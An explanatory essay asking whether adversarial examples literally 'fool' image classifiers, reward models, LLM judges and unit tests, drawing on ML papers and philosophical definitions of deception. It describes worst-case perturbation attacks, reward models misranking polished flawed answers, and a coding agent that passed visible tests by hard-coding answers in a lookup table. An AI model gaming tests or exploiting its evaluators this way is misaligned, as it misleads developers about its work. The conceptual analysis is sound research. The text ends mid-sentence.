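# Whether adversarial examples literally fool neural classifiers and reward models

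## Classifiers, reward models and unit tests, and how each is exploited

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. The best-known ones target image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Researchers commonly say that such inputs "fool" the classifier, and they say the same of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers so that training can raise the score. Fooling a person means making them believe something false. Whether a network can be in a comparable state depends partly on how it works, and these systems work in quite different ways.

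Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by an amount too small for a viewer to notice. The output of the classifier GoogLeNet changed from "panda", at 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", at 99.3% (percentages from the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture). Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, gave reward models pairs of answers in which polished prose hid a flaw in the worse answer, and every model they tested scored some of the flawed answers above the sound ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents (language models that write and run programs) to build a C compiler. One agent's program passed 97% of the tests the agent could see by looking up each test input in a table and returning a stored answer.

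A test suite has no beliefs, so it cannot literally be fooled. It is harder to say whether classifiers and reward models differ from a test suite in any way that matters here.

### Classifiers and worst-case perturbations

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. At 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 150,528 entries. A neural network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and the last layer outputs one number, the logit, for every category. The softmax function then turns the logits z into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

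F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the category with the largest value, written C(x) = argmaxᵢ F(x)ᵢ in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). People often call that largest value the network's confidence, as with the 99.3% for "gibbon". That figure depends on how far the gibbon logit exceeded the others, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it matches how often such labels are right.

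During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower a cost J, which is high when the network assigns a low value to the label that people gave the picture. An attacker can use much the same calculation to raise the cost by changing the picture while holding the weights fixed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this and found hardly perceptible changes that altered the network's label. Such a change is a worst-case perturbation, meaning that the attacker looks for the most damaging change up to a given size.

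The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs one label if the sum is positive and another if it is negative. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a picture has a score of −0.4. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. Raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score per input, or 1.0 in total. The score rises to +0.6, and the label flips. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.03.

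Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, the score shifts by ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. An attacker can therefore shift the score further when there are more inputs, without changing any one of them more. With 150,528 inputs and weights of 0.1, changing each input by less than 0.0001 would shift the score by 1.0.

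A deep network is not linear, but the same researchers treated it as roughly linear in the neighbourhood of a given picture. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the cost responds to each pixel value, keeps only the sign of that response, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the cost:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, θ stands for the network's weights, x for the picture and y for the correct label. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered pictures, at an average confidence of 97.6%. (Whether near-linearity is the real reason why deep networks are vulnerable remains in dispute.)

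Adversarial training, which adds altered pictures to the training data, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four high-performing classifiers trained this way. The classifiers label 71% to 80% of unaltered photographs correctly, but 42% to 62% when AutoAttack may shift each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for this kind of robustness.

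Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has built to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is small. In one of their cases, a pirate crops a boxing broadcast so that copyright software fails to match it. Viewers can see the cropping but do not mind it. They point out that a hand-written classification algorithm may be as open to such attacks as a learned network, and they connect adversarial examples with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it.

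### Reward models and LLM judges

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers train reward models on comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The usual training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies to answers as follows:

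P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

In this formula, x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the answer people chose and y_r is the one they rejected. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Adding 100 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the losses, so a single score has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

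Most reward models begin as language models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one that its developers made from the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by attaching a linear predictor to the last hidden layer. When such a network has processed a prompt and an answer, its final layer holds a long list of numbers for the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). This list is the last hidden state, h. The linear predictor is the reward head, a list of weights w of the same length, and the score is the product of the two:

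r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

At this last step, a reward model is linear, like the toy classifier with 1,000 inputs. A flawed answer outscores a sound one exactly when w · (h_flawed − h_sound) is positive, meaning that the difference between their hidden states has a positive component along the reward head's weight vector w. Someone attacking an image classifier can set the pixel values directly, but someone attacking a reward model can produce a given h only by finding words that lead to it.

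Liu and colleagues call a pair of answers "fooled" when a reward model scores the flawed answer above the sound one. The eight reward models they tested failed in this way on between 12% and 29% of the pairs with a polished but flawed answer. Some models did far worse on other patterns. For example, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the sound answer higher in only 21% of pairs where the researchers had made the flawed answer by removing the proper caveats from a professional one, such as an answer on law or compliance.

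In training, the words need not come from an attacker at all. Developers adjust a language model, called the policy π, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second, weighted by β, penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point π_ref. This procedure tends to make any kind of answer that the reward model overrates more frequent, whether or not anyone intended it. The result is a hacked output, which scores well but is bad by the standard the evaluator was meant to apply.

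A large language model (LLM) judge does the same job as a reward model but has no reward head. Developers prompt an ordinary language model to compare two answers, or to grade one against a rubric, and it generates a verdict as text. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) formally defines a judge as a map from a question and two answers to a distribution over verdicts, and a reward model as a map from a question and one answer to a number. When both answers are in one prompt, their order can sway the verdict, a weakness that scoring each answer separately avoids.

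A judge's output is also less clearly defined. Some evaluation software ignores the generated text and takes whichever verdict token has the highest logit at the first position. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three judges from the Qwen3 family did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On the 924 pairs where some judge did not open with one, the forced first-token verdict flipped 89.7% of the time when the researchers swapped the two answers, compared with 47.5% when they let the judge finish its text. Some of a judge's apparent bias can therefore be an error in how people read its output.

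### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on fixed inputs and compares each result with a value that the test's author wrote down. No part of the test is learned. A test of an addition function might require that add(2, 3) return 5. A function that adds its inputs will pass, and so will one that always returns 5.

The C compiler of Zhao and colleagues is a larger example of the second kind of function. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The resulting program passed 0% of the tests hidden from the agent. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Outright exploits like this were rare in their experiments.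 More often, an agent wrote real code for each feature separately, and the features failed when a hidden test combined them. One database program with no stored answers passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The hidden tests are also finite, and the researchers caution that passing them does not prove a program correct.

Code that stores a test's answers leaves the test unchanged. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes code that fits only the visible tests from tampering, in which an agent weakens the checks or rewrites the expected values.

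### Activations and probes

Researchers cannot tell from outputs alone whether a system registered what was wrong with an input. If the system is a neural network, they can also record its activations, the numbers its layers compute for a particular input, such as the last hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on recorded activations to find out what can be read from them, such as whether an answer is correct.

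A linear probe on the last hidden state computes a weighted sum, as a reward head does, and differs only in its weights. If the probe can separate sound answers from flawed ones using the same hidden states from which the reward head scores the flawed answers higher, then those states contained the information needed to tell the answers apart, but the reward score did not reflect it.

A probe can succeed by picking up a surface feature such as length, so researchers retrain probes on shuffled labels and remove the influence of surface features before they trust the result. The network also may not use the information that a probe can read. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that information can be decoded from a judge's activations, that editing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information in reaching its verdict. Their experiments support the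 first two and leave the third open. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses probes to predict which verdicts will reverse when the two answers change places, and claims "predictive signal but not causal use".

### What the outputs should track

A classifier's label should name the object in the picture, but this standard is hard to apply when an attacker has altered the picture. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an altered picture is no longer a photograph of any real scene. By convention, they count a label as a mistake if it differs from the one people gave the unaltered picture, assuming that the alteration was too small to change the true class.

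A reward model's scores can be checked against the preferences recorded in its training data or against the quality of the answers, which is what its developers want it to measure. If the people who compared the answers were fooled by polished writing, a reward model that scores a polished falsehood higher is accurate about their preferences but wrong about quality. An LLM judge's verdict should follow the criteria in its prompt, which may explicitly include accuracy. Unit tests are the clearest case, because a pass means that the program returned the expected values on the listed inputs. A compiler that looks up those values in a table does return them, so the test result is correct, but the developer is wrong to conclude that the program compiles C.

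These differences raise two questions. The first is whether "fool", when applied to a classifier or a reward model, is a metaphor, a technical term for causing a wrong output, or a literal description of causing something like a false belief. The second is whether exploiting a reward model is any closer to deception than passing a unit test by hard-coding the expected output.

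## How researchers have used the word "fool"

A paper about images that "fool" a network can show whether its authors were attributing a belief to the network, making a comparison or applying a definition. It can't show whether the network has beliefs, because the authors measured labels and scores. The word alone doesn't settle the question, just as astronomers writing that the sun rises doesn't lead anyone to conclude that it moves around the earth. Defining "fool" without mentioning belief doesn't show that the network has no beliefs, either.

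### From evasion to fooling images

Early work on attacks against classifiers dealt with spam, fraud and malware, where the attackers are people with an obvious motive. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes an adversary who tries to make a classifier "produce false negatives" and who "learns to defeat it". A false negative here is a junk message or fraudulent payment that the classifier passes as legitimate. Spammers can cause one by padding a message with words typical of ordinary mail. The vocabulary comes from contests, which one side can win without deceiving the other.

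Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, wrote of "evasion". Their classifier computes a number g(x) for a file x and labels the file legitimate if the number is negative. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for

x* = argmin g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the file has changed and d_max is the most change allowed. An optional extra term steers the search towards files that resemble known legitimate ones, which the researchers call mimicry. Both words describe what the attacker does. They require nothing of the target except a wrong label, just as a burglar can evade a motion sensor that has no opinion about burglars. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of this research, kept "evasion" as the name for attacks on a trained classifier's inputs.

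Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial examples" in 2013, used words that describe the network rather than the attack. They wrote that their networks "misclassify" images and have "blind spots", and asked how a network that generalises well could be "confused" by images that look just like ordinary ones.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune bred pictures with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps whichever one a network scores highest for some category. Many of the results looked to people like static or abstract patterns, yet the network labelled them as familiar objects. With the more successful of two ways of encoding the pictures, its median confidence was 88% across the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers called these pictures "fooling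 images" and wrote that networks "believe" them to be familiar objects. They say they had hoped to get recognisable pictures, so they had not been trying to deceive the network.

"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" reports that when a network was retrained with 9,000 fooling images as an extra category, its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88% to 12%. A network trained this way can correctly label a picture "fooling image", so the phrase here names a kind of picture rather than an effect on the network classifying it.

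Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that these pictures belong to what researchers had long called a "rubbish class", meaning inputs that a person would put in none of the available categories. On simpler datasets, random noise was enough without evolving images. When they fed noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98% of the inputs. "False positive on a rubbish input" describes the same event as "fooled by a fooling image" without attributing a belief to the network.

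Later papers used "fooling" to separate these pictures from slightly altered photographs. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) defined a fooling image as one with no source class, meaning that it did not start as a picture of anything. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) divided adversarial examples into "fooling" ones, which are nonsense that a machine recognises as a valid input, and "perturbed" ones, which are meaningful inputs whose label changes when they are slightly altered. Under this division, the panda that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon is a perturbed example and not a fooling one, although researchers would commonly say that it fools the classifier.

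### Mistakes and disagreements with people

Authors also differ over what makes the target's output wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the attacker's goal as making the model "give the wrong output". Elsayed and colleagues likewise define adversarial examples by the mistakes they cause, and they call defining them by disagreement with human judgement a common misunderstanding. They argue that under that definition, there could be no adversarial examples for people. On some tasks, human judgement also doesn't determine the correct answer. For example, someone in a hurry may well misjudge whether a number is prime.

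Other authors do include human judgement in the definition. *When Not to Classify* (2017) describes a successful attack as one that makes the classifier reach a decision that "disagrees with a consensus human decision". Papernot and colleagues describe an attacker who wants inputs that the targeted network misclassifies but that people, or other classifiers, still classify correctly.

"Fool" fits the definition based on mistakes better than the one based on disagreement with people, because someone who has been fooled believes something false, not just something unpopular. But the two definitions are hard to separate in image recognition, where even Elsayed and colleagues rely on people's labels to decide what counts as a mistake.

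Whether people and a machine disagree also depends partly on the task researchers give the people. Lepori and Firestone studied distorted audio clips that a speech recogniser transcribes as commands. Earlier researchers had reported that no listener could make out the messages. Lepori and Firestone's listeners could not easily transcribe such clips either, but they could tell them from the same clips played backwards, finish familiar phrases that the clips began, and solve simple sums that the clips contained.

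The statistician Cosma Shalizi questioned the word "mistake" in slides for a reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. Networks are trained to do well on pictures like those in their training data, and even ten million pictures leave large gaps around each one. Training doesn't make the network behave smoothly inside those gaps, so, Shalizi wrote, "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do". This is a good reason not to call the behaviour a malfunction, but "gibbon" is still the wrong label for a panda, because the developers wanted labels that name the object.

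### Metaphor, technical term or literal claim

A sentence such as "the image fooled the network" can be read in at least three ways. As a metaphor, it compares the network to a deceived person, and readers are expected not to take the comparison too far. As a technical term, "fooled" is shorthand for a condition on inputs and outputs, such as a wrong label after a small change to the input. As a literal claim, the sentence attributes something like a false belief to the network.

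The wording rarely settles whether an author means "fooled" literally, but the author's inferences can help. A reader can replace "was fooled" with "gave a wrong output" and check whether the author's conclusions still follow. If they do, the argument does not depend on the model having a belief. An author who meant the word literally might argue, for instance, that a network fooled into seeing a lion will answer other questions as though a lion were there, which does not follow from a wrong label alone.

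The technical reading is clearest where authors write the condition down. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, look for a perturbation p that satisfies

K(I + p) → ℓ_target, with ℓ_target ≠ ℓ_true and ‖p‖ ≤ η

where K is the classifier, I the image and η the limit on the size of the change. They state that the requirement ℓ_target ≠ ℓ_true "ensures model fooling". They also try to stop fooling from "leaking": a perturbation designed to turn the label "ostrich" into "German shepherd" should not do the same to pictures of jellyfish. Leaking makes sense for a rate of label changes, but it would be an odd thing to say of a deception.

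Liu and colleagues are just as explicit about reward models. They call a pair of answers "fooled" when r(x, y_flawed) > r(x, y_sound). The word describes the pair here, whereas in ordinary English it would describe the reward model. The researchers use these pairs to work out a correction to the reward head, and "misranked" would have served them equally well.

Researchers have also applied the word to LLM judges. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yulai Zhao, Haolin Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judges often marked a response as correct when it contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". They report false positive rates, which again count wrong verdicts without implying anything about what the judge believed.

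Other papers mix the readings. Goodfellow and colleagues describe noise images that "fool the model into believing" that an airplane is present with at least 50% confidence. The threshold matches their rule for noise inputs, which counts any probability above 0.5 as an error, so the phrase may be less literal than it sounds. Elsewhere they write that radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern, "have low confidence when they are fooled". One such network mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% on its mistakes. A person who gave a claim a 1.2% chance of being true would not believe it, so here "fooled" can only mean that the network's label was wrong.

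Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly write about what networks "believe" and "see", but in their conclusion they explain that networks are "easily fooled in that they classify many unrecognizable images with near-certainty" as familiar objects. They conclude that networks and people recognise objects differently. They also warn that an attacker might get past a face-recognition camera with a picture that looks like noise. They suggest that networks rely on local features more than on an object's overall structure, partly because removing repeated elements from a fooling image often lowered the network's confidence slightly. These inferences all rest on labels and confidence values, so they still hold if "fooled" is replaced with the description of how networks classify the images.

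One inference that Goodfellow and colleagues draw even counts against the literal reading. From the existence of adversarial examples they conclude that classifiers with excellent test results have not learned "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. But falsely believing that a picture shows a gibbon seems to require some concept of a gibbon. If the network has none, it can output the word "gibbon" without holding that belief. (It might have a crude concept that fails on unusual pictures, in which case the literal reading would still be possible.)

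The wording that comes closest to a literal claim is in an article for general readers, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), which uses "intentional deception" for altering an image so that a model confidently misclassifies it. The intention is the attacker's. The article says that altered images "trick" or "mislead" models but only "influence" or "bias" people. People have beliefs, but in these experiments they still saw the original object clearly, while the models labelled it as something else. The choice of verb therefore reflects how much the alteration affected the answer, not whether the viewer has a mind. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) follows the same pattern, with attacks that "deceive" a network while human perception "is not deceived".

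These examples show that researchers can define "fool" precisely without mentioning belief, and that even those who mention belief can reach their conclusions without it. The examples cannot show how common each usage is.

### Warnings about loaded terms

If an argument doesn't depend on the model having a belief, one may ask why it uses the word "fooled". Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, complained about programmers who named a procedure UNDERSTAND and then took the name as evidence of what the procedure did. He called such names wishful mnemonics. He suggested renaming the procedure G0034 and seeing whether the programmers could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. Replacing "fooled" with "gave a wrong output" is the same kind of test.

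Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, made a related complaint about suggestive definitions, in which an author coins a technical term whose everyday meaning implies things the author hasn't argued for. Their examples include "curiosity" and "fear" as names for training techniques. "Fooled" implies a victim, a false belief and often a culprit, none of which appears in Liu and colleagues' formula.

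The obvious reply is that a defined term misleads nobody who reads the definition. Mathematicians have used "group" and "field" in technical senses for generations without confusing anyone. McDermott himself observed that "GPS", originally short for "General Problem Solver", had become a colourless name for a particular puzzle-solving program, though only after causing much needless excitement.

The reply works for Liu and colleagues, who define "fool" in one line. It works less well for Nguyen and colleagues, who write in their abstract that networks "believe" things but explain "easily fooled" only in the conclusion. Many people will read only the title or abstract. Defining "fool" also doesn't clarify the undefined words around it, such as "believe" and "see".

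Even careful readers can miss important distinctions, because a definition based on scores groups together cases that may differ in important ways. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, for example, the visible tests scored a lookup table above a real C compiler. By the standard that Liu and colleagues apply to reward models, the test suite was fooled too. Their inequality would also hold whether a reward model's internal states marked the flawed answer as good, marked it as flawed without affecting the score, or carried no information about quality. Only the first case looks much like a false belief, and readers cannot distinguish the three from the scores alone.

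## What definitions of deception require of the one deceived

Philosophers disagree mostly about what deception requires of the deceiver, for example whether it must be intentional. The traditional definition requires the target to have beliefs. But biologists want to say that insects deceive one another, and they and philosophers of biology have proposed weaker conditions, some of which a reward model might meet.

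### False beliefs

Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Mahon objects in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) that this is too broad because it would include, for example, a speaker who passes on an honest mistake. The traditional definition excludes such cases by requiring the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally, while knowing or believing that it is false.

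"Deceive" is a success verb, so someone who tells a lie that the listener doesn't believe has lied but has not deceived the listener. Likewise, an attacker who fails to change the label a classifier assigns has not deceived the classifier. Changing the label deceives the classifier only if it causes the classifier to believe something false.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional definition of deception allows the target to be anything capable of having beliefs, possibly including chimpanzees, dogs and infants. (Lying is different, because a liar has to address someone he believes to be a person.) Nothing in the definition excludes a classifier merely because it is a machine.

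Mahon lists six variants, most of which relax what the deceiver must do. Under one, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe deceives someone if he convinces her that it is safe and it is actually dangerous. Another covers sustaining a false belief as well as creating one. Broader variants include making someone lose a true belief, or preventing them from gaining one, for example by hiding part of the newspaper. The broadest, from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, does not require intention.

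Every variant of the definition refers to belief. A unit test has no beliefs, so it cannot be deceived, even on a variant that counts preventing a true belief as deception, because it could not have gained one anyway. Whether classifiers and reward models can be deceived depends on whether they have beliefs, and the definitions do not explain how to find out. The deceiver's intention matters only if they do. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, were hoping for recognisable pictures when they evolved their "fooling images". If their networks had beliefs, the researchers deceived them by accident on Chisholm and Feehan's definition, and did not deceive them at all on the traditional one.

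### Evidence and tampering

One of Mahon's variants adds an evidence condition, which requires a deceiver to cause the false belief by bringing about evidence for it. Suppose Andrew wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. If Andrew writes a book that claims to prove this and it convinces Ben, he has deceived Ben. If he produces the belief by operating on Ben's brain, drugging him or giving him an electric shock, he has not. Getting Ben to read somebody else's book doesn't count either, because Andrew didn't bring about that evidence. By the same reasoning, someone who builds an adversarial picture might deceive a classifier, but someone who searches a photo library for pictures that it already mislabels would not.

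It is less clear whether a perturbation is evidence or tampering. It leaves the network's weights alone and arrives as an ordinary input, much as the book does. But the book counts as evidence because Ben bases his belief on what he reads, not because of how it reaches him. A flashing light that gave him delusions would also reach him through his eyes, and it would be tampering.

A feature could count as evidence if it usually goes with the conclusion. Polished writing would then qualify whenever polished answers are better on average, but a bare colon, which some LLM judges have marked as a correct response, would not. A pattern of tiny pixel changes would qualify only if similar patterns were more common in ordinary pictures of gibbons than in other pictures. This standard is too strict for people. A fortune-teller can deceive a client with tea leaves, which predict nothing, because the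 client treats them as evidence. It is hard to say what it would mean for a network to treat something as evidence, because networks pass every input, ordinary or altered, through the same weighted sums.

Clear cases of tampering change the target itself, for example by editing a network's weights. Neither hard-coding a unit test's answers nor polishing an answer for a reward model changes the target. The evidence condition therefore distinguishes between ways of attacking a target, but it does not separate reward models from unit tests.

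### Changes in probability

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of *Photinus* females and eat the males that approach. Biologists regard this as a standard case of deception, although fireflies presumably have neither intentions nor beliefs. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a way of describing such cases that mentions neither. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give his measure of the information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q:

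I(m, q) = log₂( P(q | m) / P(q) )

P(q) is the probability of q without the signal m, and P(q | m) is its probability given the signal. The result is positive if the signal makes q more probable, negative if it makes q less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of another state.

Suppose half of all answers are good, but 80% of polished answers are good. Polish then carries log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits about "good" and log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 bits about "bad". If a polished answer is bad, its polish misinforms, because it raises the probability of "good" and lowers the probability of "bad".

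The same calculation works for a unit test. Suppose 60% of the addition functions that programmers submit are correct, but 95% of those that return 5 for add(2, 3) are. Returning 5 then carries log₂(0.95/0.6) = 0.66 bits towards "correct" and log₂(0.05/0.4) = −3 bits towards "incorrect". A function that always returns 5 is incorrect, so it also misinforms, and by this measure more strongly than the polished answer.

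*Altruistic Deception* (Birch, 2019) explains that the measure's probabilities are objective, so the receiver needs no degrees of belief. This makes the measure easy to apply, but it also means that we can't infer anything about the target's internal state from the result. For an adversarial picture, it is also hard to say what the probabilities are. There may have been no pictures with that exact pattern of pixel changes before the attack, so there is no record of how many of them showed gibbons.

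Skyrms distinguished deception from misinformation by also requiring the sender to send the signal systematically and to benefit to the receiver's detriment, though he thought the harm to the receiver did not matter much. A policy in training benefits from polish in the limited sense that high scores make polished answers more frequent. But when a reward model overrates a bad answer or a unit test passes a bad program, this harms the developers rather than the model or the test. So neither system can be deceived if deception must harm the receiver, but both can be if it need not.

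Another difficulty arises once receivers adapt. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, an essay on an online forum, works through a simplified version of the firefly case, in which a male approaches an area that may contain a mate, a predator or nothing:

| What the area contains | Before a flash | After a flash, if only mates flash | After a flash, if predators flash too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
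| Predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

When the first predator copies the flash, males still respond as if only mates flashed, so they wrongly rule out a predator. If later generations adapt so that their responses match the last column, a predator's flash doubles the probability of a predator, which is 1 bit in the right direction. It also doubles the probability of a mate, which is 1 bit in the wrong direction, so the flash still misinforms by Skyrms's definition.

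Don Fallis and Peter Lewis disagree, because they count a signal as deceptive only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate and benefits the sender. The flash makes the adapted males' probabilities more accurate, because it correctly rules out the possibility that the area is empty. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is therefore not deceptive. Birch objects that biologists treat this kind of mimicry as a core example of deception.

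He also points out that there is no agreed measure of accuracy. An example from a comment on the forum essay shows how two common measures can conflict. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest point in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says it is in the south. The searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so accuracy improves by the logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability of the true state. But the probability for south also rises, to 2/3, so accuracy worsens by the Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors for all four directions. The error grows from 0.75 to 0.89. Most people would call this witness deceptive, whichever rule they preferred.

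Training a policy against a reward model can have an effect similar to the fireflies' adaptation. If every answer ends up polished, P(good | polished) equals P(good), so polish carries 0 bits about whether an answer is good. Polish then misinforms relative to the answers in the reward model's training data, but not relative to the answers the model is now scoring, even though its weights are fixed and it gives polished answers the same scores as before. Saying that polish misinforms the reward model itself requires a condition on the model's internal states.

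### Functions and false content

Artiga and Paternotte wanted one definition of deception that covers both fireflies and people. They require it to distinguish deception from mere error (the error condition), and prefer that it also fit what scientists and ordinary people call deception (the extensional condition). Requiring intention would satisfy the error condition but exclude fireflies. Requiring that the deceiver benefit and the target be harmed would exclude white lies that help the listener and harm the liar.

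They propose that a state is deceptive if it leads to a misinformative state and has the function of causing one (or of keeping the target from acquiring some piece of information). On the theory they use, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. If a capuchin monkey gives an alarm call because it mistakenly thinks a predator is near, the call misinforms other monkeys. But alarm calls exist because they often carried correct information about predators, so this is error, not deception. The *Photuris* flash counts as deception because it exists to misinform.

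Functions can also come from intentions, so the functional definition covers ordinary liars. If they can also come from learning, people can deceive without intending to. Suppose a salesman repeats whichever phrases sell, without noticing that one of them works because customers wrongly take it to promise a refund. He has deceived them under the functional definition but not under the traditional one. This matters for language models because training can reinforce a way of writing even if nobody chose it in order to mislead.

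Whether the definition covers reward models depends on what a misinformative state is, which Artiga and Paternotte initially left open. Birch argued that if the state has to resemble a belief, the definition excludes animals without beliefs, but if it can be any internal state that shifts probabilities in the wrong direction, the definition includes too much. For example, if an animal has a single alarm call for two kinds of predator, each call raises the probability of the predator that is not there, even though the caller is informing the others as well as it can.

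Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, reply that the target must end up in a state with false representational content. Representational states are about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, but having one doesn't require concepts or sophisticated thought. A signal that leaves several possibilities open is not normally aimed at producing a false state. It leaves the receiver without the whole truth, which Artiga and Paternotte no longer count as deception.

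They also require that a deceptive trait produce the false state by being a partial copy of something else, which they call the model. For example, a stick insect's shape has the function of causing the same state in a predator that a twig would, but with false content. The model need not exist. One moth caterpillar looks like a snake without resembling any particular species of snake, and a liar can copy what an honest speaker would say even if nobody has ever said it.

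Some parasites alter the nervous systems of small crustaceans, a biological counterpart of brain surgery. The crustaceans then swim near the surface, where predators are more likely to eat them. Artiga and Paternotte suggested in their earlier paper that a full theory might need to take such cases into account. The mimicry account's copying condition also excludes these cases, because a parasite that acts directly on a nervous system doesn't work by copying anything.

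Polished but flawed answers fit the copying condition well, because they are partial copies of good answers. So does the lookup table, which copies a real compiler's results on the visible tests. A slightly altered panda doesn't look like a gibbon to people, but Artiga and Paternotte hold that what matters is how similar the copy appears given the observer's perceptual abilities. It might therefore count as a copy for the classifier. (If every input that produced the label "gibbon" counted as a copy of a gibbon, however, the condition would exclude nothing.)

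Whether a unit test, a classifier or a reward model can be deceived therefore depends on whether it can have a state with false content. A pass on a unit test has true content, because the program did return the expected value. A classifier or reward model would qualify only if it had an internal state that misrepresented the object in the picture or the quality of the answer. There is no agreement on when an internal state represents such things.

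False content also matters when attackers evade a detector. According to Artiga and Paternotte, an animal that blends into its background deceives a predator if it keeps the predator in a state with roughly the content "there is no prey around". If the predator has no such state, the animal has merely gone unnoticed. Similarly, a spam filter that labels every message "junk" or "legitimate" gives a wrong verdict when a spammer evades it, whereas a scanner that only raises alarms may give no verdict when evaded.

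### Learned responses

Birch proposes a definition of deception that does not require false content. One of his aims was to allow for deception that helps its target, and he found a likely case in the pied babbler, a southern African bird. Adults make a purring call when they feed their young, who learn to associate the call with food. After an alarm, adults make the same call without food, and fledglings follow them away from the predator.

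On his account, a signal S that a sender gives in situation X is biologically deceptive if and only if it meets four conditions:

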